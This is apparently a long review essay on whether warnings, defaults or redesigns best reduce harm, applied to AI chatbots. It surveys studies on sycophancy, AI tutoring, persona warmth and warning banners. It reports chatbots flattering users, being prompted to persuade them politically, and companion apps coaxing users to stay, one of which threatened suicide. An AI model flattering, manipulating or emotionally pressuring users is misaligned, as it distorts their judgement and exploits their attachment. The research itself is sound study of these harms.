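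Australia has tried something close to a default. Since May 2019, online betting companies there have had to make customers either set a deposit limit or decline to. On one site the number of limits set each month rose from 4 to 187, according to the University of Sydney's *Voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021), but the count doesn't show what share of customers set one or whether they bet less. Across six sites in the year to June 2019, 83% of 39,853 accounts used none of the tools studied, and about one in four of those with a deposit limit loosened it. They had to wait two weeks for the change, but Sally Gainsbury, one of the researchers, said the delay had not discouraged people enough.

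### Rules that apply to everyone

A mandatory limit doesn't rely on people opting in, but it can still leave most of them unaffected if it is too loose. The betting company bwin capped how much any customer could deposit. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) reports that only 160 of 47,000 customers (0.3%) exceeded the cap in two years of records. These customers' betting was, if anything, slightly worse afterwards. For a cap like this, *u* in the calculation above is better read as the share of people whose behaviour the cap constrains.

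Norway's loss limits constrain more people, at least among the heaviest gamblers. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* cites a review which suggests that mandatory limits may be the only kind that reduces the harm from excessive gambling, but that high-risk gamblers may move to less regulated companies. In a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, very few reported gambling elsewhere after reaching their limit, and four-fifths liked the limit. These answers are self-reported, and a survey of the company's own customers could easily miss people who had left for another site.

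In September 1998 the UK imposed a mandatory limit on paracetamol packs, 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies, to reduce deaths from overdose. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* reports that most hospital patients interviewed after overdoses had planned them for only a very short time, and had often used tablets already at home. A smaller pack may therefore protect someone in a crisis who would never read the leaflet, and it barely inconveniences someone with a headache.

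Deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell by 27% after the rule limiting pack sizes, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before it to 154 in the six years after. But in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, Morgan and colleagues found little evidence that the rule caused the fall. They asked whether paracetamol deaths had fallen differently from other fatal poisonings, because if all of these were already declining, a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the smaller packs with a fall that had other causes. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, say readers could be forgiven for finding the conclusion puzzling, given the size of the fall.

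Later evidence tends to support the pack-size rule but is not conclusive. According to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*, England and Wales appeared to see smaller overdoses and fewer deaths and liver transplants, but Scotland, where the same law applied, did not. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of reviews from December 2025, cites one review in which five of six studies found that hospital admissions fell by 11% to 31%. That review found mixed evidence on deaths, while a later one linked smaller packs to fewer deaths. Overdoses remain common, with an estimated 50,000 hospital visits a year in England for paracetamol alone. The rule probably saved some lives, but nobody can safely attribute the whole fall of 58 deaths a year to it.

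### Ranking the measures

| Measure | How many people it reached | What happened to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gambling limit, offered to existing customers | 0.7% (Heirene and Gainsbury) to about 4% (bet365) | Less betting among those who set one, but they chose to; no clear effect of a better design across all bet365 customers |
| Voluntary gambling limit, offered at or near sign-up | 22% to 45% (Ivanova and colleagues) | No reduction in losses |
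| Voluntary screen-time limit that was hard to override | 89% (Brookings) | 22 minutes less social media a day |
| Default gambling limit | Everyone, unless they changed it | Lower chosen limits in an online experiment; spending untested |
| Forced break of 15 minutes | Everyone who played for an hour | A longer pause, then the same level of betting as after short breaks |
| Smaller paracetamol packs | Everyone who bought a pack | Deaths fell by 27%; cause disputed |

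Mandatory measures reach the most people, followed by defaults. Voluntary tools reach far fewer, unless the people offered them already want them. Effects on behaviour don't follow the same order. The clearest reduction in a randomised trial came from a voluntary screen-time limit, which had two advantages that most gambling limits lack: nearly everyone took it up, and they could not easily undo it in a weak moment. Mandatory measures have the strongest case in theory, but governments seldom introduce them in a way that allows a clean comparison.

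Most of these measures, like cigarette warnings, only had to reduce use, but a delay on every chatbot answer would slow down correct answers as well as wrong ones. Cognitive forcing is meant to avoid this, but it needs to be tested separately. A break reminder that a user can dismiss with one click, such as ChatGPT's, is closer to the slot-machine pop-up than to a 15-minute break.

Defaults may transfer more easily to AI systems. A chatbot company that wants people to check its answers could put a "show sources" option in the settings menu, where perhaps 4% of users would switch it on. It could instead open the sources beside every medical answer and let users close them. This default would reach far more people without hiding or delaying correct answers, though users would still have to read the sources.

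## The case for changing the AI system instead of warning its users

Showing the sources beside every medical answer changes the product, but it still relies on users to read them. Some researchers would change the answers instead. They argue that if a chatbot flatters people or does their homework for them, the company should fix the chatbot, because it can do that once for everyone, while a warning has to work on each user separately.

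Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make the general version of this argument in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. They distinguish policies that help individuals cope with a system (the i-frame) from policies that change the system (the s-frame). Both are behavioural scientists who had long worked on the i-frame. They imagine a slum where tenants keep falling ill. A well-meaning scientist might encourage the tenants to use soap and boil their water, which would suit the landlord, but rules on sanitation and safe drinking water would do far more. On this view, "Check important info" is like the advice to boil water, because it asks users to cope with an AI system's errors and leaves the system unchanged.

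Individual remedies often have small effects. Chater and Loewenstein cite an analysis of 126 randomised trials by two American "nudge units", which make small changes to letters, forms and choices to try to steer people. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges reported in academic journals. The difference is mostly because journals tend to publish the successes.

Small remedies may also weaken support for larger ones. In one experiment, people who heard about a possible nudge towards green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax, but their support rose when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. A mandatory chatbot disclaimer might likewise weaken support for stricter rules, though this is only an analogy. A meta-analysis that Chater and Loewenstein cite also found that people's own green actions only slightly reduced their support for environmental policies.

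Chater and Loewenstein also argue that corporations promote individual remedies because such remedies threaten their business less than regulation does. Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Disclosure* with Loewenstein, dismissed this as a conspiracy theory. In *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) reply that companies would not need to coordinate in secret, since each is pursuing its own interests.

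A chatbot company can easily give different versions to different users, so it can test redesigns in randomised trials, just as it can test warnings. Other system-level policies are usually hard to test, because a government can rarely change the law for a random half of its citizens.

### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Sycophancy researchers have made the most direct case for changing the AI system. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer, on average, in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

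The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who got a sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right afterwards than people who got a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Nobody checked who apologised, so the second figure reflects only stated intentions. In two related experiments with imagined conflicts, what the reply said about the conflict affected people's judgements, but a colder tone or a statement that an AI had written the reply made no detectable difference.

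In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude from an experiment with labels that the models' behaviour must improve. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study of users, also suggests that prevention will depend mainly on changing the models.

### A tutor that withholds the answer

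*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, compares two chatbots built on GPT-4 in a randomised trial at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot, some with one designed as a tutor, and the rest with only their books and notes. The tutor's hidden prompt included the correct solutions, common student mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

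| Practised with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The two AI rows show the average for books and notes plus each design's estimated effect. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, which is 5.4 points out of 100, or a standardised effect of about −0.2. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores roughly unchanged.

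When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it got only 51% right. But Bastani and colleagues conclude that its errors did less damage than students' use of it as a "crutch". The harm therefore came mainly from overdependence, and a chatbot that never made a mistake might have caused it too. Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and people who believe a tool is helping them have little reason to heed a warning about it.

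No class saw a warning, though, so the trial can't show that redesigning the AI works better than warning its users. The tutor also differed from the plain chatbot in two ways, having both the correct solutions and instructions to withhold them. And the tutor only prevented a loss, since students who used it did no better on the exam than those with books.

A much larger trial, with 7,200 students, did find gains. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, and most chose to make students attempt problems before getting answers. Scores on exams without AI were 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations higher in these classes than in classes that had to wait a term for their tools. The waiting classes carried on as usual, so the trial doesn't show that the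 tools work better than a plain chatbot.

Off-the-shelf AI does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that undergraduates who had it while studying a new topic scored higher on later tests taken without it. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write their essays.

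### A warmer persona

Tone alone can change how much people use a chatbot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, ran a field experiment on Agnes AI, a platform based in Singapore. For 18 days, 4,865 new users got a warm, empathetic persona and 4,721 got a concise, neutral one, both running on the same model. The warm persona raised the number of sessions by 8.1%, their total duration by 10.6% and the number of exchanges by 24.2%.

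The warm persona increased return visits most among people who had come to socialise. They had 49.4% more later sessions, compared with 12.2% more for people who had come with a task.

More use isn't necessarily worse. Users with the warm persona also created 12.3% more files, such as images and reports. The experiment didn't measure whether people checked answers or felt better or worse. It also had no group with an ordinary persona, so part of the difference may come from the neutral persona putting people off. Still, a company worried about excessive use could adjust the chatbot's manner before adding a break reminder. This might do nothing about bad advice, since tone made no detectable difference to people's judgements in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

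### Turning statements into questions

Some fixes don't require a company to retrain its model. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics and turned each into ten matching statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two AI graders scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Scores were close to zero for questions and higher for statements. They also rose with the user's apparent certainty. For example, "I am convinced that…" drew more sycophancy than "I believe that…".

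The fix is a hidden instruction that takes the model through three steps:

1. It reads the user's message, such as "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds."
2. If the message is not a question, it rewrites it as one without pronouns: "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?"
3. It answers the question it has just written.

In a second version, a separate model rewrites the user's message and passes on only the question. The model that answers doesn't receive the user's opinion, so it can't adjust its answer to match.

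Both versions of the rewriting reduced sycophancy more than an instruction to respond "without being sycophantic". In the study's statistical model, that instruction cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 46%. Rewriting cut them by about 62% when the same model wrote the question and answered it, and by about 81% when a separate model wrote the question.

These percentages describe a fairly mild problem, since the median score across all responses was only 1 out of 15. The test used single AI-written messages and no human users, so it doesn't show whether people would make better decisions. Rewriting can also remove important information. If "I'm convinced I should stop taking my tablets" becomes "Is stopping medication a good idea?", the message no longer shows that the user plans to stop. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what users mean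 in medical and mental health conversations.

Users can also rephrase their own messages, but they would have to know the technique and remember to use it when they feel most certain. A hidden instruction applies to every user, so *u*, the uptake in the earlier formula, is 1.

### People like agreeable chatbots

Companies may hesitate to make such changes because users often prefer the version that is worse for them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The researchers call the resulting incentives for companies "perverse". Developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, which can directly reward agreement.

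Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured the conflict between accuracy and approval using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, told two others to be agreeable, one more strongly than the other, and left the fourth unchanged. When a simulated user kept challenging the answers, the version told to put accuracy first was accurate 81.9% of the time, the unchanged version 59.6%, and the one told most strongly to be agreeable 8.7%.

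The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions and another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version, but not significantly less than the sycophantic ones.

A company that cares about ratings would therefore have a reason not to release the objective version. But the two sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one, so adding more flattery may bring little commercial gain. Each version had only about 50 participants per study, so the studies could have missed modest differences. Participants also discussed matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, where they could see little benefit from accuracy. They might rate a chatbot differently if it had just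 given in to them about the dose of a medicine.

Protective designs don't have to be unpopular. In the trial at 19 universities, students' course evaluations did not change detectably, although the estimated effect was slightly negative.

### Apps that ask users to stay

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have an even stronger incentive to please, because they profit from the user's attachment. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The chatbots coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. When one user suggested ending the relationship, the chatbot threatened suicide.

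Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns", because they benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. With sixteen volunteers, mostly found through online communities, the study can't show how common these messages are. It is also hard to tell from a chat whether a company planned a message or a model simply produced it. Either way, a break reminder on such an app would have to compete with messages urging users to stay, so it would be simpler to stop sending those messages.

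### Errors, bad choices and rival products

Critics of relying on redesign point out that every AI system makes errors, so users will always have to check some answers. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) argues that developers are responsible for reducing sycophancy, but that technical fixes are not enough unless users also learn to recognise it. A better system could even make users less careful.

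Even so, a more accurate system can leave users with fewer errors even if they check its answers less. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 answers in 100 right and its users catch three of the ten wrong ones, which leaves seven. If the company raises accuracy to 98% and users stop checking, only two wrong answers get through. To do as well at 90% accuracy, a warning would have to get users to catch eight of the ten wrong answers. This assumes that the remaining errors are no more harmful than before, which may not be true if people start trusting the chatbot with more serious decisions.

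Designers may also choose badly on users' behalf. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a training method in which the model simulates the views of the people affected by a conflict. The paper acknowledges that a model trained to push back may criticise users who did nothing wrong, and that the simulated views may reflect stereotypes. The same worry applies to laws that restrict products. Johnson and Dana, two critics of Chater and Loewenstein, warn that bad regulation can do far more damage than a bad nudge.

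Chater and Loewenstein agree that caution is necessary, but reply that companies already design the choices people face for profit, and that democratic debate should settle how much protection consumers get. Leaving a chatbot unchanged is not neutral either, since on one of Naveed and Fain's tests the ordinary version agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time without being told to. Some protective designs leave the final choice to the user. Chen and Hiniker cite the dating app Bumble, which automatically blurs nude pictures and lets the recipient decide whether to look.

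The objection that people will switch to a rival product is harder to answer. In the Turkish school, staff watched students to make sure they didn't open other websites, but a student at home who gets only hints from an AI tutor can ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer. For illustration, if a redesign halved the harm for those who stayed but a fifth of users left for a product as harmful as the old version, total harm would fall by 40% instead of 50%. Rules that covered every company would reduce this loss.

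A less restrictive design might also keep more people using the system. Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, found that Chinese pupils preparing for a high-stakes exam resisted tutors that made them work through a series of questions before showing the answer. Pupils short of time wanted to see the answer and then decide whether they needed the explanation. The researchers built a tutor that gave quick access to the answer, along with steps that pupils could open and ask about. They tried it with only 12 pupils over 12 days, too small a test to show whether pupils learned more from it than from a tutor that withholds answers.

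## Do warnings on chatbots change what people do, or only what they think of the chatbot?

Two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether warning users about a chatbot's faults helps. In one, warnings lowered people's opinion of a flattering chatbot but did not clearly change how they judged their own quarrels. In the other, a warning that chatbots can be told to persuade made people's political views shift less, without clearly lowering their trust in AI.

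### Banners above a flattering chatbot

For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The model had a hidden instruction to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Everyone except a control group saw a warning banner above the chat for all eight turns. The mildest warning read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A stronger one said that the chatbot might agree with users and validate them even when they were wrong. The most severe added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

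The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The other two lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their sense that it was objective and their interest in using it again, with standardised effects between 0.11 and 0.18. They did not make people feel less understood or cared for. Neither banner reliably changed how far participants afterwards said they had been in the right, or whether they said they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

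Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but the gap may be smaller than it sounds. The two stronger banners lowered people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, and their trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11. Only the effect on trust is statistically significant, but the estimates are similar in size.

The researchers had also decided in advance to conclude that a banner didn't work only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. The intervals for people's sense of being in the right reach 0.19 and 0.20, so that question remains open. The result for making amends is firmer, with estimates of 0.06 and −0.01, and the interval for the most severe banner excludes any improvement above 0.09. The banners may have made people slightly less sure they were in the right, but there is little sign that they made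 people more willing to make amends.

Every participant, including the control group, talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show what share of the flattery's influence a banner removed. Cheng and colleagues had measured that influence earlier by comparing sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots, but without these banners.

### A warning about persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with American participants. In one, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle.

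Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models sound confident but aren't always accurate or balanced, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

Participants rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot. The warning reduced the shift in views by 1.81 points in the housing experiment and by 3.23 points in the other experiment, where the confidence interval just included zero. A longer warning, which also revealed which way the chatbot would argue, reduced the shift by 3.50 points, not significantly more than the shorter one. Trust in AI in general fell by less than a point, which was not significant. Combining all the results, Orchinik and Rand conclude that warnings cut the shift in views by 48.1%.

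The housing experiment came closer than most to measuring an action, because it included an incentivised choice about which of two charities should receive $100. But it averaged that choice with four opinion items into a single score.

### Half, or a quarter?

People who saw no warning moved by 8.42 points on average, so a 48% cut would be about four points. But when Orchinik and Rand pooled the warning's effect in points instead of percentages, it came to 2.06 points, or 24% of 8.42.

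An invented example shows how both figures can come from the same data. Suppose that on housing, people move four points without a warning and two points with one. On immigration, they move 16 points without a warning and 14 with one. The warning cuts movement by 50% on housing and 12.5% on immigration, an average of about 31%. But total movement across the two topics falls from 20 points to 16, a cut of 20%.

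Let *c* be the shift on a topic without a warning and *w* the number of points that the warning removes. Pooling percentages averages *w*/*c* over the topics, while the other method divides the average *w* by the average *c*. Pooling percentages therefore gives topics on which people barely moved as much weight as topics on which they moved a lot. That is reasonable if a warning removes a fixed share of any influence, but it overstates how much movement the warning prevents if the warning mostly removes a fixed number of points.

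A real meta-analysis also gives more weight to estimates that look more precise, which can push a pooled percentage up. Of the 32 estimates that Orchinik and Rand combined, 30 came from the experiment with 15 issues. If participants were spread evenly, each of those 30 estimates compared about 27 people who saw a particular warning with about 27 who saw none. When the 27 without a warning move a lot by chance, the warning looks more effective on that issue. The percentage also looks more precise, because the researchers divide by a larger number, so it counts for more in the average.

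The confidence intervals give some reason to suspect this. In points, the interval runs from 0.73 to 3.40, so the top is more than four times the bottom. In percentages, it runs only from 36.8% to 59.5%, even though dividing by another noisy number usually makes an estimate less certain.

The 24% figure is rough too, and could be too low. The 2.06-point estimate is close to the result of the housing experiment, which was larger and more precise. If people in that experiment moved less than average, 8.42 is too large a number to divide by. Some of the 8.42 points probably weren't persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and the chatbot usually argued in that direction. The reduction seems to be between a quarter and a half, which either way was about two points on a 100-point scale.

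### How much the two results conflict

The 2.06-point effect may be no larger than the one that Ibrahim and colleagues could not confirm. If people's views had a standard deviation of 25 points (a guess), 2.06 points would be a standardised effect of about 0.08. The best estimate of the flattery banner's effect on people's sense of being in the right is about the same size.

Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect because they asked the same question before and after the conversation, which removes most of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards. With a simple comparison like theirs, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect *d* is roughly

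*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.15, the smallest the researchers planned for, takes about 700 participants, which is the number they recruited. Detecting *d* = 0.08 takes 2,450. If they had also asked beforehand, and the two answers had correlated at 0.8, about 880 would have been enough to detect the smaller effect.

The trust results don't contradict each other either, because Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot that participants had just used, whereas Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general. Someone can decide that a particular chatbot is sycophantic without changing their opinion of generative AI.

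Some difference remains, though. People's willingness to make amends hardly changed. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings about sycophancy did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy causes in political discussions.

### Warnings about mistakes

The line under ChatGPT's text box warns about error, not flattery or persuasion. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings. Participants played doctors and sorted tissue images into healthy and diseased, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI system suggested an answer for each of the first 60 images. It was wrong about ten of them, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. Participants then sorted another 25 images without the AI's help.

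The table shows how often people misclassified images with the mix that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and message | First 60 images (AI on, except in the last row) | Last 25 images (AI off) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% … are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
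| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, with 175 students, people who read that 20% of the suggestions were wrong did better than people who read nothing about accuracy. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing errors rather than accuracy, but the difference between those two messages was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, a general statement that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased substantially reduced errors.

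The same statement barely helped in the third experiment while the AI was on. With about 80 people per group, chance could account for much of the difference between the second and third experiments. More strikingly, warned participants got about 30% of these images wrong, compared with 4% for people who had no AI.

Once the AI was off, warned participants had an error rate of 15%, against 24% for unwarned participants. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from absorbing the AI's bias. The unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so lasting protection is plausible but not established.

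In the first experiment, warnings did not seem to make people reject correct suggestions, since errors on the other images were equally rare in all three groups. Participants who doubted a suggestion could check it by looking at the picture. Chatbot users can seldom check an answer that easily, and warnings may work better when a glance is enough to check.

Results vary even when the task involves images. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

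Doubting ChatGPT hurt pupils' results in an Estonian experiment where its answers were hard to check. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year school pupils eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of them wrong. Nineteen pupils first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

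| | Read the full text | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions (overreliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right suggestions (underreliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Only the rise in underreliance was statistically significant. Pupils saw equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, and the results, taken at face value, suggest that the text led them to reject about 2.5 extra right suggestions for every extra wrong one. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and the text had the same effect, pupils would lose about 22 right answers for each wrong one they avoided. The study had only 36 pupils, so that ratio could easily be far off.

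Pupils who rejected a wrong suggestion usually still chose a wrong answer. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong suggestions and then chose the correct answer only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. A longer lesson may help more. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop improved pupils' judgement of AI answers in a science task.

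The trial by Kıyak and colleagues is the most direct test of ChatGPT's actual wording, and the standard line made no detectable difference to medical students' diagnoses. They suggest a floor effect, in which the students already gave the advice so little weight that a warning could hardly lower it. The students gave it about half the weight that people give to advice in comparable experiments. They had also committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, unlike someone who opens ChatGPT because they have no idea. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect on people who trust the advice more.

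General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt. They had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, but only three of the 18 studies in its main table tested one: the trial of medical students, an experiment on AI-generated misinformation, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compared a disclaimer with other aids. In the misinformation experiment, measures that drew attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Similarly, the flattery banners lowered trust more clearly than they changed judgements.

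According to the review, telling people where a system fails is more promising. Such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text warning people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. A specific warning such as "often wrong about page numbers" helps readers know what to check, unlike a general one such as "can make mistakes".

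### Intentions and ratings

Several experiments measured only what people said they would do. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about travel and sleep. Half saw versions with source labels and a note advising them to check the answer with authoritative sources or a professional. This group's intention to check averaged 4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the others, and they rated the answers as slightly less trustworthy. Their willingness to follow the chatbot's advice hardly changed.

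The experiment also recorded one small action, opening a panel of source information after the questions. Of the participants who had seen the added cues, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of the rest (adjusted odds ratio 1.76, interval 0.95 to 3.27). This result is encouraging but uncertain, and it measures curiosity more than checking, because the panel held only a brief neutral note. The answers on the screenshots were also deliberately cautious, so participants had no dangerous mistakes to catch.

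Video may help people decide which questions to ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without university degrees. On a five-point scale, intentions to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions averaged about 2.4 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control group. Intentions to ask lower-risk questions did not change. A blunt warning does not produce this selective response, but the study did not track what participants went on to ask ChatGPT.

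People are also bad at judging whether a warning affected them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages of advice with a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top, or with no disclaimer. Placement made no significant difference to how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its influence at 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Some also took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which raised their confidence. The sample is tiny, but people gave nearly the same answer when they had seen no disclaimer, so a company can't learn much by asking them how much one influenced them.

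### Why a warning might work in one case and not another

A warning about a chatbot's intent may be easier to use than one about its errors. People who know that a chatbot is trying to turn them against a housing plan can discount everything it says against the plan, without having to find false statements. They can't tell which way to adjust if they know only that it makes mistakes.

A warning about flattery does suggest which way users should adjust their beliefs, but they still can't tell whether a particular compliment was deserved. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that she was right in a quarrel. An honest chatbot would side with her 80% of the time if she was right and 20% of the time if she was wrong, while a sycophantic one would always side with her. If she never suspects flattery, the chatbot's support should make her 86% sure. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is sycophantic,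 its support should make her 69% sure. If a banner raises that suspicion to 70%, she should still be 65% sure, so even a perfect reasoner who fully accepts the banner would lower her confidence by only four points.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), half of the 24 participants noticed no difference between a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and many of those who did notice attributed it to their own prompts. *The AI remembers you but the governance audit doesn't*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues at MIT. In the model, even a rational user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic, and who receives only true information, drifts into false beliefs.

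Another possibility, one of three that Ibrahim and colleagues raise, is that flattery works through feelings that a written label doesn't change. The banners changed how objective the chatbot seemed but not how understood people felt, and *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* links people's preference for sycophantic chatbots to feeling understood. Judgements about oneself may also be harder to change than views on housing. But Marvel and Ju's warnings failed in political conversations, so the subject can't be the whole explanation.

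Whether the chatbot argues against people or agrees with them may matter more. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against people, and a warning gave them a reason to keep the opinion they already held. The flattering chatbot agreed with people, so heeding a warning meant giving up a comfortable belief. People probably accept a warning more readily when it supports what they already think. This would also fit Marvel and Ju's result, and perhaps the tissue experiments, where the warning encouraged people to trust their own eyes.

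Two further suggestions by Ibrahim and colleagues have less support. The first is that general warnings don't seem personally relevant. But Orchinik and Rand's general warning had an effect, and adding details about the conversation people were about to have made no detectable difference. The second is that a warning makes people feel they understand the system, so they rely on it more. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Puppart and Aru for this, but the pupils in that study accepted fewer of the system's suggestions, both right and wrong, after reading the text.

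Timing can't be ruled out, because neither large experiment varied it. Orchinik and Rand's participants read a paragraph before they started, while Ibrahim and colleagues' banner stayed on the screen. A paragraph on its own page may get more attention than a banner. Still, people must have read the banners, or their trust would not have fallen. The sessions were also all short, so they don't show how people respond to a warning they have seen every day for a year.

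### An experiment that could decide

The two large experiments differ in wording, subject, direction and measurement. A single experiment could separate the effects of these differences by randomising three things. Participants would discuss either a political issue or a conflict of their own, with a chatbot that either supported their position or argued against it. They would read Orchinik and Rand's warning about persuasion, the warning about flattery or no warning, with both warnings shown in the same place and at the same moment. Everyone would rate their position before and after the conversation.

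| If the results differ because of | then warnings should reduce the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|
| the wording | only when they describe an intent to persuade |
| the subject | on political issues but not on personal conflicts |
| the direction | when the chatbot argues against people but not when it supports them |
| the measurement | by a similar small amount everywhere |

That makes 12 groups. Under the earlier assumptions, each would need about 880 people, for a total of roughly 10,600, a little over three times as many as Orchinik and Rand had. With results averaged over both subjects, an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a warning that works against argument but not against flattery, if the effect is again about 0.08.

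The chatbot's manner would have to stay the same throughout the study, because *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) points out that agreeing with someone is different from being pleasant to them, and either could change a person's mind. To measure behaviour as well as opinions, the researchers could invite people to write to the person they had quarrelled with and count how many sent an apology.

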